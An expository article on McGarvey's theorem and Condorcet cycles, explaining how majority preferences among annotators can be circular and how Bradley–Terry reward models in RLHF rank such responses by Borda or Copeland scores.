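# McGarvey's theorem and cyclic preferences in pairwise human feedback

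## Majority preferences and how human feedback becomes a reward

McGarvey's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, McGarvey (1953) proved that simple majority votes between pairs of alternatives can produce any pattern of results, including circular ones, even when each voter has a consistent ranking. The theorem is now also relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train language models on large collections of pairwise human judgments, and the usual method condenses those judgments into one number per response.

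The simplest circle needs only three people. Suppose three annotators (people who judge a model's answers) rank three responses to the same prompt:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, although no individual annotator's preferences are circular. Whichever response a developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

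The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet presented this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it using thirds of a population instead of three people. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a version with groups of any size, and the cycle remains as long as each group makes up less than half of the population. If 40% of people rank the responses ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, then A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Each majority consists of a different pair of groups, so the three results need not form a consistent ranking.

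### Rankings, shares and tournaments

A ranking is a strict order of all n responses from best to worst. It is transitive, so anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. There are six possible rankings of three responses, 24 of four, and n! (n factorial) of n. A profile is the collection of all v annotators' rankings, such as the table above. The majority share of A over B is the fraction of annotators who prefer A to B. A beats B when that share exceeds one half.

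Most of the theory sets ties aside. An odd number of annotators rules them out, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) add in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a more precise comparison can settle any that remain. Without ties, every profile yields a tournament, which records the single winner of each pairwise comparison. A tournament does not record the margin, so a 51% win and a 99% win look the same.

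A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a loop in a tournament, such as A over B over C over A. Liu and colleagues prove that any tournament with a loop contains a loop of exactly three. Suppose a longer loop begins A over B over C. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop of three. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter loop, and repeating this step eventually produces a loop of three.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Condorcet's example has none, but a set of responses can contain a cycle and still have a winner. In a four-response example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B with 51%, B beats C with 51% and C beats A with 54%, which forms a cycle. D is the Condorcet winner because it beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51% respectively.

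### Inconsistent people and inconsistent groups

A single annotator can also have cyclic preferences. For example, an annotator who judges each pair by its most striking difference might pick A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is shorter, and C over A because C is friendlier. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes preference cycles to this mechanism, in which "different attributes dominate different comparisons", and lists disagreement among annotators as a separate problem. The two problems overlap, though, since disagreement alone produces the cycle in Condorcet's example.

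McGarvey's theorem assumes that every annotator has a consistent ranking, so disagreement among annotators can produce cycles even when none of them is careless. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption, remarking that a model could not align with even a single person whose preferences were circular.

The sizes of the majorities can sometimes distinguish the two cases. Someone with a ranking can agree with at most two of the three links "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the same people judge all three pairs, the three majority shares therefore add up to at most 2, so they cannot all exceed two thirds, which is the share on each link in Condorcet's example. Shares of 75% on every link would prove that somebody was inconsistent.

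People who judge language models' responses do disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. After excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators split over which response was better on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of the disputed pairs and traced most of the disputes to taste or vague prompts. In one disputed pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response was 356 words long and the other 53.

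These datasets contain plenty of disagreement, which is necessary for a majority cycle among people with consistent preferences, but not sufficient. For example, if two groups have exactly opposite rankings, they disagree about every pair, but the majority's ranking is that of the larger group and contains no cycle.

### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on such judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the version that later work usually cites. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on answers that people had written, then took three steps that involve preferences.

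In the first step, the model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator says which are better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to speed up the work, had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

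Next, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a language model with its final layer changed so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until the responses annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. It can then score responses that no human has judged.

In the last step, developers train the original language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to maximize as

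average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and β sets how much drift developers will tolerate. If training reaches the exact optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward). Take two responses that started out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.69. With β at 1, the better-scoring one ends up twice as likely as the other. With β at 5, it ends up about 32 times as likely. Small errors in the reward can thus become large changes in what the model writes.

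### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It says that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards.

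Each comparison in the data then contributes a penalty, the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. With equal rewards, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Developers look for the rewards that minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

In this formula, the reward difference equals the logarithm of the odds. Differences add up, so odds must multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one, which is 80% of the votes. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that majority preferences can be free of cycles and still break this rule. In Condorcet's example, A gets a third of the votes against C instead of the required four fifths, so no set of rewards fits.

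The formula rests on an assumption that Halpern and colleagues describe as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Under that assumption, a 2-to-1 split is a measurement with some error. If the split instead reflects two different tastes, fitting the reward becomes a way of counting votes, whether or not developers intended it to be.

### How several people's labels become training data

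Suppose three annotators label the pair A and B, and two of them choose A. Developers can take a majority vote and record a single label, "A wins". Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this on purpose, and Zhang and colleagues call it standard. Developers can instead pool the labels, keeping all three as separate training items. A variant in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) stores A's share of the votes as the label, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side.

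The choice changes what the loss rewards. Write p for A's majority share and d for the reward difference r(A) − r(B). The average loss on the pooled labels is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and its slope in d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) equals p, that is, where the predicted probability matches the share. For a share of two thirds, the best difference is log 2, or about 0.69. After a majority vote p becomes 1, and the loss keeps falling as d grows. A 2-to-1 split and a unanimous verdict then push the rewards apart in exactly the same way.

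That calculation treats one pair alone, whereas a real reward model scores thousands of prompts with one set of parameters, and its predictions reflect the vote shares less accurately. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, one using majority votes and the other using pooled labels. On pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-vote model gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.79, and the pooled-label model gave it 0.67. Pooling made the predictions milder, but both models favored one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones.

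Some developers reduce disagreement in the data before training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair. The developers kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those differed widely, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

Many datasets don't have multiple labels per comparison to pool. Xiao and colleagues note that each comparison usually gets one label, because a second would double the cost. *ResponseRank* (2025) picks one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single annotator for most comparisons. By contrast, the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces, has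 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

Individual labels can still form a loop. Xiao and colleagues give the example of three labels, A over B, B over C and C over A, which may come from one person or from three. They argue that such loops could occur in OpenAI's batches of four to nine responses, since they know of no rule requiring an annotator to give a strict ranking. That seems doubtful for the InstructGPT data. If one annotator ranks the whole batch, every pair follows that ranking and no loop can form. A loop can form only if each pair is judged separately or several annotators work on the same responses.

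A loop in single labels also doesn't prove that the population has a majority cycle. Suppose a different, randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. If the population splits as in Condorcet's example, the three labels form a loop one time in three. But they also form a loop about 18% of the time in a population that has no majority cycle and fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with shares of two thirds for A over B, two thirds for B over C and four fifths for A over C. To find out what a group prefers, developers need several labels on the same pair.

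Even complete data would not settle which tournaments a group of people with consistent preferences can produce. Three responses make three pairs, which allow eight tournaments. Six of these match a ranking, and a unanimous group can produce any of them. The other two are Condorcet's cycle and its reverse, and three annotators can produce either one. Ten responses make 45 pairs and allow about 35 trillion tournaments, of which only about 3.6 million match a ranking, so the question remains for nearly all of them.

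## McGarvey's theorem: statement, proof and limits

McGarvey proved that annotators with consistent rankings can produce every one of these tournaments, and patterns with ties as well. For any list of pairwise results over n responses, where each pair is a win for one side or a tie, some group of annotators will produce exactly that list by majority vote, even though each annotator has a strict ranking of all n responses. The proof shows how to construct the group.

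### Building the profile

To produce one required win, x over y, the proof adds two annotators. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining responses below in some order, say alphabetical. The other ranks the remaining responses in the reverse order, then x, then y. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) call two such rankings a McGarvey pair in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*.

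Both annotators prefer x to y, so x gains a two-vote lead over y. Their votes cancel out in every other contest, because they rank any two of the remaining responses in opposite orders, and one annotator ranks x and y above all the remaining responses while the other ranks them below.

We do the same for every win on the list and put all the annotators in one group, adding nobody for tied pairs. Each required winner then leads by exactly two votes, and each tied pair stays tied. If every pair on the list is tied, two annotators are enough, one with any ranking and the other with its reverse. The construction works whether or not the wins form cycles, because each win has its own two annotators and the other annotators' votes on that pair cancel out.

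### Four responses and twelve annotators

Suppose the list requires A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, which is a cycle of four, and also A over C and B over D. Every response loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The recipe gives these 12 rankings, written from best to worst:

| Required win | Annotator with the pair on top | Annotator with the pair at the bottom | All annotators who prefer the winner |
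|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1: ABCD | 2: DCAB | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 |
| B over C | 3: BCAD | 4: DABC | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11 |
| C over D | 5: CDAB | 6: BACD | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 |
| D over A | 7: DABC | 8: CBDA | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 |
| A over C | 9: ACBD | 10: DBAC | 1, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 |
| B over D | 11: BDAC | 12: CABD | 1, 3, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 |

Every contest ends 7 to 5. Between A and B, for example, annotators 1 and 2 both prefer A, and each of the other five rows has one vote for A and one for B. Annotators 4 and 7 have the same ranking, but this doesn't affect the proof.

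In general, n responses make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a tournament takes n(n − 1) annotators. The winner of each contest gets one vote more than half of them, which is a majority share of

1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)).

With four responses, the winner of each contest gets 58% of the votes. With ten responses, the construction needs 90 annotators, and every contest ends 46 to 44. With 100 responses, it needs 9,900 annotators, and every contest ends 4,951 to 4,949.

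### How many annotators are necessary

The recipe uses more annotators than necessary. Three annotators with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and DABC produce the same six results as the 12 in the table. When the number of annotators is even and no contest is tied, every winner leads by at least two votes, so removing any one annotator doesn't change a result.

A larger reduction in the number of annotators comes from letting two of them settle many contests at once, as Erdös and Moser (1964) do in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*. Suppose one annotator ranks responses a₁, a₂, a₃ above b₁, b₂. The other reverses the order inside each group but keeps the a's above the b's. The two agree on all six contests between an a and a b, and cancel out on the rest. With a single response in the upper group, two annotators can settle all of that response's wins if one puts the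 uninvolved responses at the bottom and the other puts them at the top in reverse order. So 2n annotators are always enough, which reduces the 12 in the example to eight.

Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, report that Stearns reduced the number of annotators needed to at most n + 2 in 1959. Erdös and Moser then proved that c × n/log n annotators are enough, for some constant c. The constant in their proof is above 100,000, so n + 2 is smaller for any realistic number of responses. Their bound still grows at the best possible rate, because Stearns had also shown that some patterns need at least a fixed multiple of n/log n annotators.

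That lower bound comes from counting. One annotator can choose among n! rankings, so v annotators can vote in at most (n!)^v ways. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs can end in a win for either side or a tie, which makes 3^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns. If v annotators can produce them all, then

(n!)^v ≥ 3^(n(n − 1)/2).

Taking logarithms and approximating log n! as n log n shows that v must be at least about 0.55 × n/log n, where 0.55 is half the natural logarithm of 3. Without ties, the 3 is replaced by 2. For 100 responses there are 2^4950 tournaments, but nine annotators can vote in only about 2^4723 ways, so they cannot produce some tournaments. Ten annotators cannot produce those tournaments either, because without ties every majority among ten is at least two votes, and removing one annotator would not change any result. Some tournaments on 100 responses therefore need at least 11 annotators, while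 102 are enough for all tournaments.

Small sets of responses require few annotators. According to Bachmeier and colleagues, three annotators can produce every tournament on up to seven responses, and the smallest tournament they cannot produce has eight responses and needs five annotators. Three of OpenAI's contractors could therefore have produced any pattern of majority preferences over a batch of seven responses if they had disagreed in the right way.

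Constructing a specific tournament that needs many annotators is much harder than proving that one exists. Counting shows that there are tournaments on 42 responses that five annotators cannot produce, but the explicit examples that Bachmeier and colleagues can construct have more than 600 million responses.

### How strong the majorities can be

Any pattern of wins is possible, but the sizes of the majorities are limited. In a cycle of three alternatives, for instance, the smallest majority is at most two thirds. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, asked how large the smallest majority can be when there are more than three alternatives.

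The reasoning behind the two-thirds limit extends to a cycle of k responses. Nobody with a ranking can satisfy all k links, because that would put the first response above itself. Each annotator satisfies at most k − 1 of them, so the k shares add up to at most k − 1 and the weakest is at most

(k − 1)/k = 1 − 1/k.

The bound is exact, because k annotators can reach it on a cycle of k responses. The first annotator's ranking follows the cycle, and each later ranking is the previous one with its top response moved to the bottom. For four responses, the rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each link then has the support of all annotators but one, or 75% of them for a cycle of four and 90% for a cycle of ten.

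Long cycles can therefore occur with near-unanimous votes at every link, but some other contests must then be closer. With the four rotated rankings, A ties with C and B ties with D. If every contest has a winner, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, and at least one contest in that cycle is won with at most two thirds of the vote, so a tournament in which every contest is won by 70% or more has no cycles.

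The limit becomes much tighter for complicated tournaments on many responses. Alon (2002), in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations*, took the closest contest in a profile and divided the winner's lead by the number of annotators. Alon proved that every tournament on n responses has a profile in which this figure is at least c/√n, where c is a fixed constant, and that for almost all tournaments no profile can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Shelah's *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* misstates the bound by putting the number of voters under the root instead of the number of responses.

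The upper limit comes from the same kind of averaging as the bound for cycles. If every winner has a share of at least s, then annotators agree on average with at least a fraction s of the tournament's results, so at least one annotator's ranking does too. An earlier theorem by de la Vega shows that in almost all tournaments, no ranking agrees with more than a fraction 1/2 + O(1/√n) of the results. In those tournaments, s can therefore exceed one half by at most O(1/√n).

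To show that majorities of this size are possible, Alon uses a game in which one player picks a contest, the other picks a ranking, and the second player wins if the ranking agrees with the contest's required result. Some ranking wins with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n), however the first player spreads the choices over contests. The minimax theorem then implies that the second player has a random mixture of rankings that does this well against every contest. If the probabilities in that mixture are treated as proportions of a population, every required winner gets at least that share of the votes. Drawing a finite group of annotators from the mixture reduces the lead, but a group of at most 1,024 × n log n annotators can still give every required winner a share of at least 1/2 + 1/(32√n).

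For 100 responses, that guarantees majorities of 50.3%, compared with 50.01% from McGarvey's recipe. It would take about 100,000 labels on a single pair to tell a 50.3% majority from a tie with reasonable confidence. If every contest has to be won by at least 55%, or even 51%, nearly all tournaments become impossible once n is large enough. The guaranteed majority is larger when only some pairs matter, because √d replaces √n if no response takes part in more than d of the required contests.

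### Free margins, constrained shares

The margin of x over y is the number of annotators who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. McGarvey's construction gives the winner of each pairwise comparison a margin of 2, but adding more McGarvey pairs produces larger margins. For example, using three pairs instead of one gives a margin of 6. Ding and colleagues credit this generalization to Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*.

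The only condition on the margins is that they must be all even or all odd, as Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) state in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. If v annotators vote and b of them prefer y, the margin of x over y is (v − b) − b = v − 2b, which is even when v is even and odd when v is odd. Any whole-number margins that meet this condition are possible. McGarvey pairs alone can produce even margins. For odd margins, we first add one annotator with any ranking, who contributes a margin of 1 in one direction or the other to every contest. The remainder of each margin is then even, so McGarvey pairs can supply it.

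The parity condition is rarely an obstacle. In *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*, Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026) needed elections with margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they doubled every margin to make them all even. This didn't change the winner, because the voting rules they were studying depend only on which margins are larger.

Free choice of margins is consistent with the limits on majority shares because the number of annotators depends on the margins chosen. With even margins, the recipe uses as many annotators as the sum of all the winners' margins. Suppose A should beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 10 votes. The recipe uses 30 annotators, and each contest ends 20 to 10, a share of two thirds. No smaller group can produce these margins. With 12 annotators, for example, a lead of 10 means 11 votes to 1, or 92% on every link, and the three shares would add up to 2.75, above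 the maximum of 2. Raising the margins to 20 takes at least 60 annotators, and the shares are again two thirds. Adding pairs of annotators with opposite rankings can always move the shares closer to one half, but moving them further from one half soon runs into the limits.

Nehring and Pivato (2010) give a geometric proof in *Incoherent majorities* that makes this visible. For three responses, the majority shares of A over B, B over C and C over A are the three axes of a cube. The six rankings are at corners, since each of their shares is 0 or 1, and the two remaining corners, which are opposite each other, represent Condorcet's cycle and its reverse. A population is a weighted average of rankings, so it can be anywhere in the solid spanned by the six corners, which is the cube with the other two corners sliced off. The center of the cube, where every contest is tied, is inside this solid.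 A small enough step from the center in any direction therefore stays inside, and the eight ways of moving up or down along the three axes correspond to the eight tournaments.

The same picture applies to more responses, but with more dimensions. Nehring and Pivato note that because any direction is available, the majorities can also be in any ratio. For example, A's lead over B can be five times B's lead over C. The rankings limit only the distance from the center.

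### Which groups can produce a cycle

The theorem shows that a suitable profile exists for every tournament, but not how likely a real group of annotators is to have one. The groups in McGarvey's proof are artificial, since they consist of pairs of people who disagree about nearly every comparison. How often cycles occur in practice has to be measured from data.

Assuming that annotators' preferences have some structure other than a ranking does not help much. Shelah takes any tournament as a template and lets each annotator hold a copy of it with the responses relabeled. Majority votes among such annotators can still produce every tournament, provided that some response in the template wins more or fewer than half of its contests. A ranking meets this condition because its top response wins all of them. A cycle of three does not. If every annotator has circular preferences over three responses,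 the majority's preferences are circular too, whereas in Condorcet's paradox the annotators have rankings and only the majority's preferences are circular.

What does rule out cycles is a restriction on which rankings people hold. The best-known restriction is single-peaked preferences, under which everyone ranks the responses by closeness to an ideal point on one line. Suppose responses differ only in length and each annotator has an ideal length. In a contest between 100 words and 300 words, annotators whose ideal is below 200 prefer the shorter response, and those with an ideal above 200 prefer the longer one. Line the annotators up by ideal length and find the one in the middle. Whichever side of 200 this person is on, more than half of the group is on the same side. The majority therefore agrees with the middle annotator in every contest, and its preferences are simply that person's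 ranking. (This assumes an odd number of annotators and no exact ties.)

Condorcet's three annotators can't be arranged in this way, because each response is somebody's last choice, and on a line nobody ranks the middle of three responses last. Maskin recounts in *Fonctions de préférence collective définies sur des domaines de préférence individuelle* that Sen and Pattanaik later found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for majority rule to give a consistent ordering. Such a restriction doesn't have to hold for every annotator. Two annotators with exactly opposite rankings cancel out in every contest, so it is enough for those left after all such cancellations to satisfy it.

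The protection holds only when responses differ along a single line. If they differ in both length and friendliness, each response is a point on a plane, and so is each annotator's ideal. Three responses that don't lie on a straight line divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking. Annotators whose ideals fall in the three regions that match Condorcet's rankings produce the cycle again.

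## What a reward model does with a majority cycle

A reward model gives each response a number, which always puts the responses in an order. McGarvey proved that annotators' majority preferences can form any tournament, including those with cycles, which match no order. The reward model still orders the responses in these cases.

### When a reward can agree with the majorities

A reward agrees with a majority if it assigns a higher number to the response the majority prefers. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no contest is tied, a reward that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

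If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward that matched all three preferences would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The same is true of longer cycles.

For the other half, we first list the responses so that each one beats the next. We can always do this by adding them one at a time, putting each new response directly in front of the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. The response just ahead of the new one must beat it, since otherwise the new one would have gone in earlier. Now suppose there is no cycle. Then each response also beats everything further down the list, because a later response that beat an earlier one would complete a cycle. Rewards that decrease down the list therefore agree with every majority.

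The theorem makes no assumption about how rewards translate into vote shares, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another one cannot rescue a cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model itself demands more, because the log-odds of each majority share p, log(p/(1 − p)), must equal the difference in rewards. Around a loop these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The log-odds around every loop must therefore add up to zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that this condition is also sufficient. The proof is simple when the data cover every pair. Let A have a reward of 0 and every other response a reward equal to its log-odds against A. For any two others, X and Y, the log-odds of X over Y must then equal r(X) − r(Y), because the log-odds around the loop X, Y, A add up to zero.

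A majority cycle always breaks this condition, because every log-odds around it is positive.

### The fit preserves averages, not contests

Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| ABC | 28 |
| BCA | 18 |
| CAB | 30 |
| ACB | 8 |
| BAC | 8 |
| CBA | 8 |

A beats B in 66% of comparisons, B beats C in 54%, and C beats A in 56%. The log-odds are 0.66, 0.16 and 0.24, which add up to 1.06 instead of zero.

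To see what the Bradley–Terry fit does with this, assume that each response can have any reward, that developers know the exact shares, and that every pair appears equally often in the data. The loss on a single pair has a slope of σ(d) − p in the reward difference d. Raising r(A) raises the difference between A and each of its competitors, so the slope of the total loss in r(A) is the sum of

σ(r(A) − r(z)) − p(A, z)

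over the competitors z, where p(A, z) is A's majority share against z. At the minimum this sum is zero. The predicted shares for A can be wrong in individual contests, but their average must equal the average of the actual shares, and this is true of every response.

That average is the Borda score, a response's average majority share against a randomly drawn competitor. It is convenient to let the draw include the response itself and count that as a tie, which adds one half to both sides. The condition then says that

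Borda score of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry found it independently.

In the example, the Borda scores are 53.3% for A, 50.7% for C and 46.0% for B. The fitted rewards, shifted so that they add up to zero, are about 0.13 for A, 0.03 for C and −0.16 for B. They predict these shares:

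| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 66% | 57% |
| B over C | 54% | 45% |
| C over A | 56% | 47% |

The reward model reverses two of the three majorities. No reward could match all three, but the order C, A, B would have reversed only the narrowest one, B over C.

Every prediction in the table is too low by the same amount, about 8.7 percentage points. This follows from the condition on averages. If the fit understates A's share against B, it must overstate A's share against C by the same amount, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. In a cycle of three, the fit therefore lowers every majority by the same number of points, just enough to make the log-odds add up to zero. This reverses any majority that exceeds 50% by less than the reduction, which here means any majority below 58.7%. One lopsided contest can make the reduction large enough to reverse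 both of the others.

For larger sets of responses, Xing shows that when all the contests are close, the fitted reward differences are approximately the least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability over strong support. The example fits this, since 38 annotators rank C first and 36 rank A first, but 36 rank C last and only 26 rank A last.

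The fit can also reverse a majority preference when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, with three of the five votes against each of the others. But A has all five votes against B and two against C, so its Borda score is 7 to C's 6, and it gets the higher reward.

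### Fitting to majority votes

If developers first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote, the same derivation applies with every share replaced by 1 or 0. A response's average is then the fraction of its pairwise majority contests that it wins, so the reward ranks responses by their number of wins, known as the Copeland score. Xiao and colleagues recommend this method for data with several labels per pair.

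It works well when there is no cycle. The top response then wins n − 1 contests, the next wins n − 2, and so on down to zero, so the rewards agree with every majority. A Condorcet winner always comes first, even if there is a cycle among the other responses. (Strictly speaking, the loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the winner's reward grows. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this without changing the order.)

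In the example with 100 annotators, however, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward and the model predicts an even split in every contest. Majority voting discards the sizes of the majorities, which were the only thing that distinguished the responses.

Longer cycles can produce partial ties. In the four-response tournament built with McGarvey's recipe, A and B win two contests each, and C and D win one each. The fitted model assigns the same reward to A and B and a lower, equal reward to C and D, even though a majority prefers D to A.

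### The choice of comparisons

So far every pair has appeared equally often. In practice, the responses that annotators compare usually come from a language model, which writes some answers more often than others. The Borda score then averages over competitors, weighting each by how often it occurs.

Suppose a fraction b of the competitors are copies of B. C does 20 points worse than A against B, by 46% to 66%. Against A and against C itself, C does 6 points better than A. C therefore has the higher Borda score when

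0.06 × (1 − b) > 0.20 × b,

that is, when b is below about 23%. Nobody has changed their mind about anything, but C now gets the highest reward.

B can also come first. If nearly all the competitors are copies of C, B has the highest average because it beats C. Any of the three responses can therefore come first, depending on how the data is collected.

Halpern and colleagues point out that paraphrases have the same effect. If the pool contains two versions of A, two of C and one of B, and annotators are indifferent between versions of the same answer, B makes up only 20% of the competitors, so C overtakes A. The number of paraphrases in a pool depends on how the model writes and how developers filter its output, and has little to do with what people prefer.

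### Optimizing against the reward

The last step of RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the three responses start out equally likely and every pair appears equally often, training on the pooled labels makes the model write A about 72% of the time when β is 10 and more than 99% of the time when β is 50, even though 56% of the annotators prefer C to A. If B makes up less than 23% of the competitors, a large β makes the model write C instead, although 54% of the annotators prefer B to C.

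With majority-vote labels, equal rewards leave the starting probabilities unchanged, however large β is. This holds only if the rewards are exactly equal, and any error in a real reward model would make them differ.

Developers may also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the updated model's responses and training it further. In the example, the first round moves the model toward A and makes B rare. C then has the highest reward, so the next rounds move the model toward C. Once C dominates, B has the highest reward, and once B dominates, A does again.

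Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study repeated updates of this kind in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* and prove that they can settle only where every response the model still writes has the same reward. If the model still writes all three responses here, that means about 15% A, 23% B and 62% C. This mixture is also the maximal lottery, meaning that no other mixture beats it on average. Dong and colleagues regard such a point as degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything.

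### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues defend ordinary RLHF. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, as is usual, and prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then respects majorities in two ways. If the labels form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it, and if one response wins all of its comparisons, it gets the highest reward. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well despite its theoretical flaws.

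The proof is correct, for the same reason given above for majority votes. With one label per pair, every share in the data is 1 or 0, so the Borda and Copeland scores coincide. But the "majority" in the theorem is then a single person's label, which is weak evidence of what most people would choose.

If an independently chosen random annotator labels each pair in the 100-annotator example, the probability that all three labels match the population's majorities is 0.66 × 0.54 × 0.56, or about 20%. A response that 60% of people prefer to each of eight others is a clear Condorcet winner, but if a different random person labels each of its eight comparisons, it wins all of them only 1.7% of the time. Otherwise the theorem does not apply to that response, and may even apply to a different one that happened to win all of its labels.

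A reward model trained on many similar prompts, each labeled once, should also end up close to the population's Borda ranking, because it averages over the individual labels. A response's expected number of wins is the sum of its vote shares against the other responses, and this sum ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

The defence also does not help when the labels themselves form a cycle. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) observe in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the requirement to agree with every majority is then vacuous, because no ranking could satisfy it. For three labels in a loop, Xiao and colleagues find that the fitted model gives all three responses the same reward, even though every available label on A and B favors A. They concede that RLHF's agreement with majorities is "largely incidental", a by-product of developers paying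 for only one label per comparison.

### Rewards that depend on a representation

Real reward models convert the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and compute the reward from that list. This lets them score new responses, but it also limits the orders they can produce, because they cannot give each response whatever number fits best.

In a simple case from Nasipuri and colleagues, the representation is a single number, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, and the reward is that number times a constant. The only possible orders are ABC and CBA, so B can never come first. Ge and colleagues showed earlier that fitting a model of this type can even give a response that every annotator prefers a lower reward than the alternative. The Borda and Copeland results are therefore best read as describing what minimizing the training loss produces when the representation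 does not restrict the possible rankings.

Dong and colleagues examine how the representation interacts with cycles. They prove that the reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse its loss is than that of a model that predicts every majority share exactly, splits into two parts. The embedding loss comes from different responses with the same representation, which must therefore receive the same reward. The agreement cost is the error that remains because no single reward function can match the shares, even after the representation has merged some of the responses.

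In the 100-annotator example, if the representation does not distinguish A from C, the reward model can learn only that the merged response beats B 56% of the time on average. With one contest left, there is no cycle and no agreement cost, but the embedding loss is 0.016 per comparison. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss disappears, but the cycle appears and the agreement cost is 0.015.

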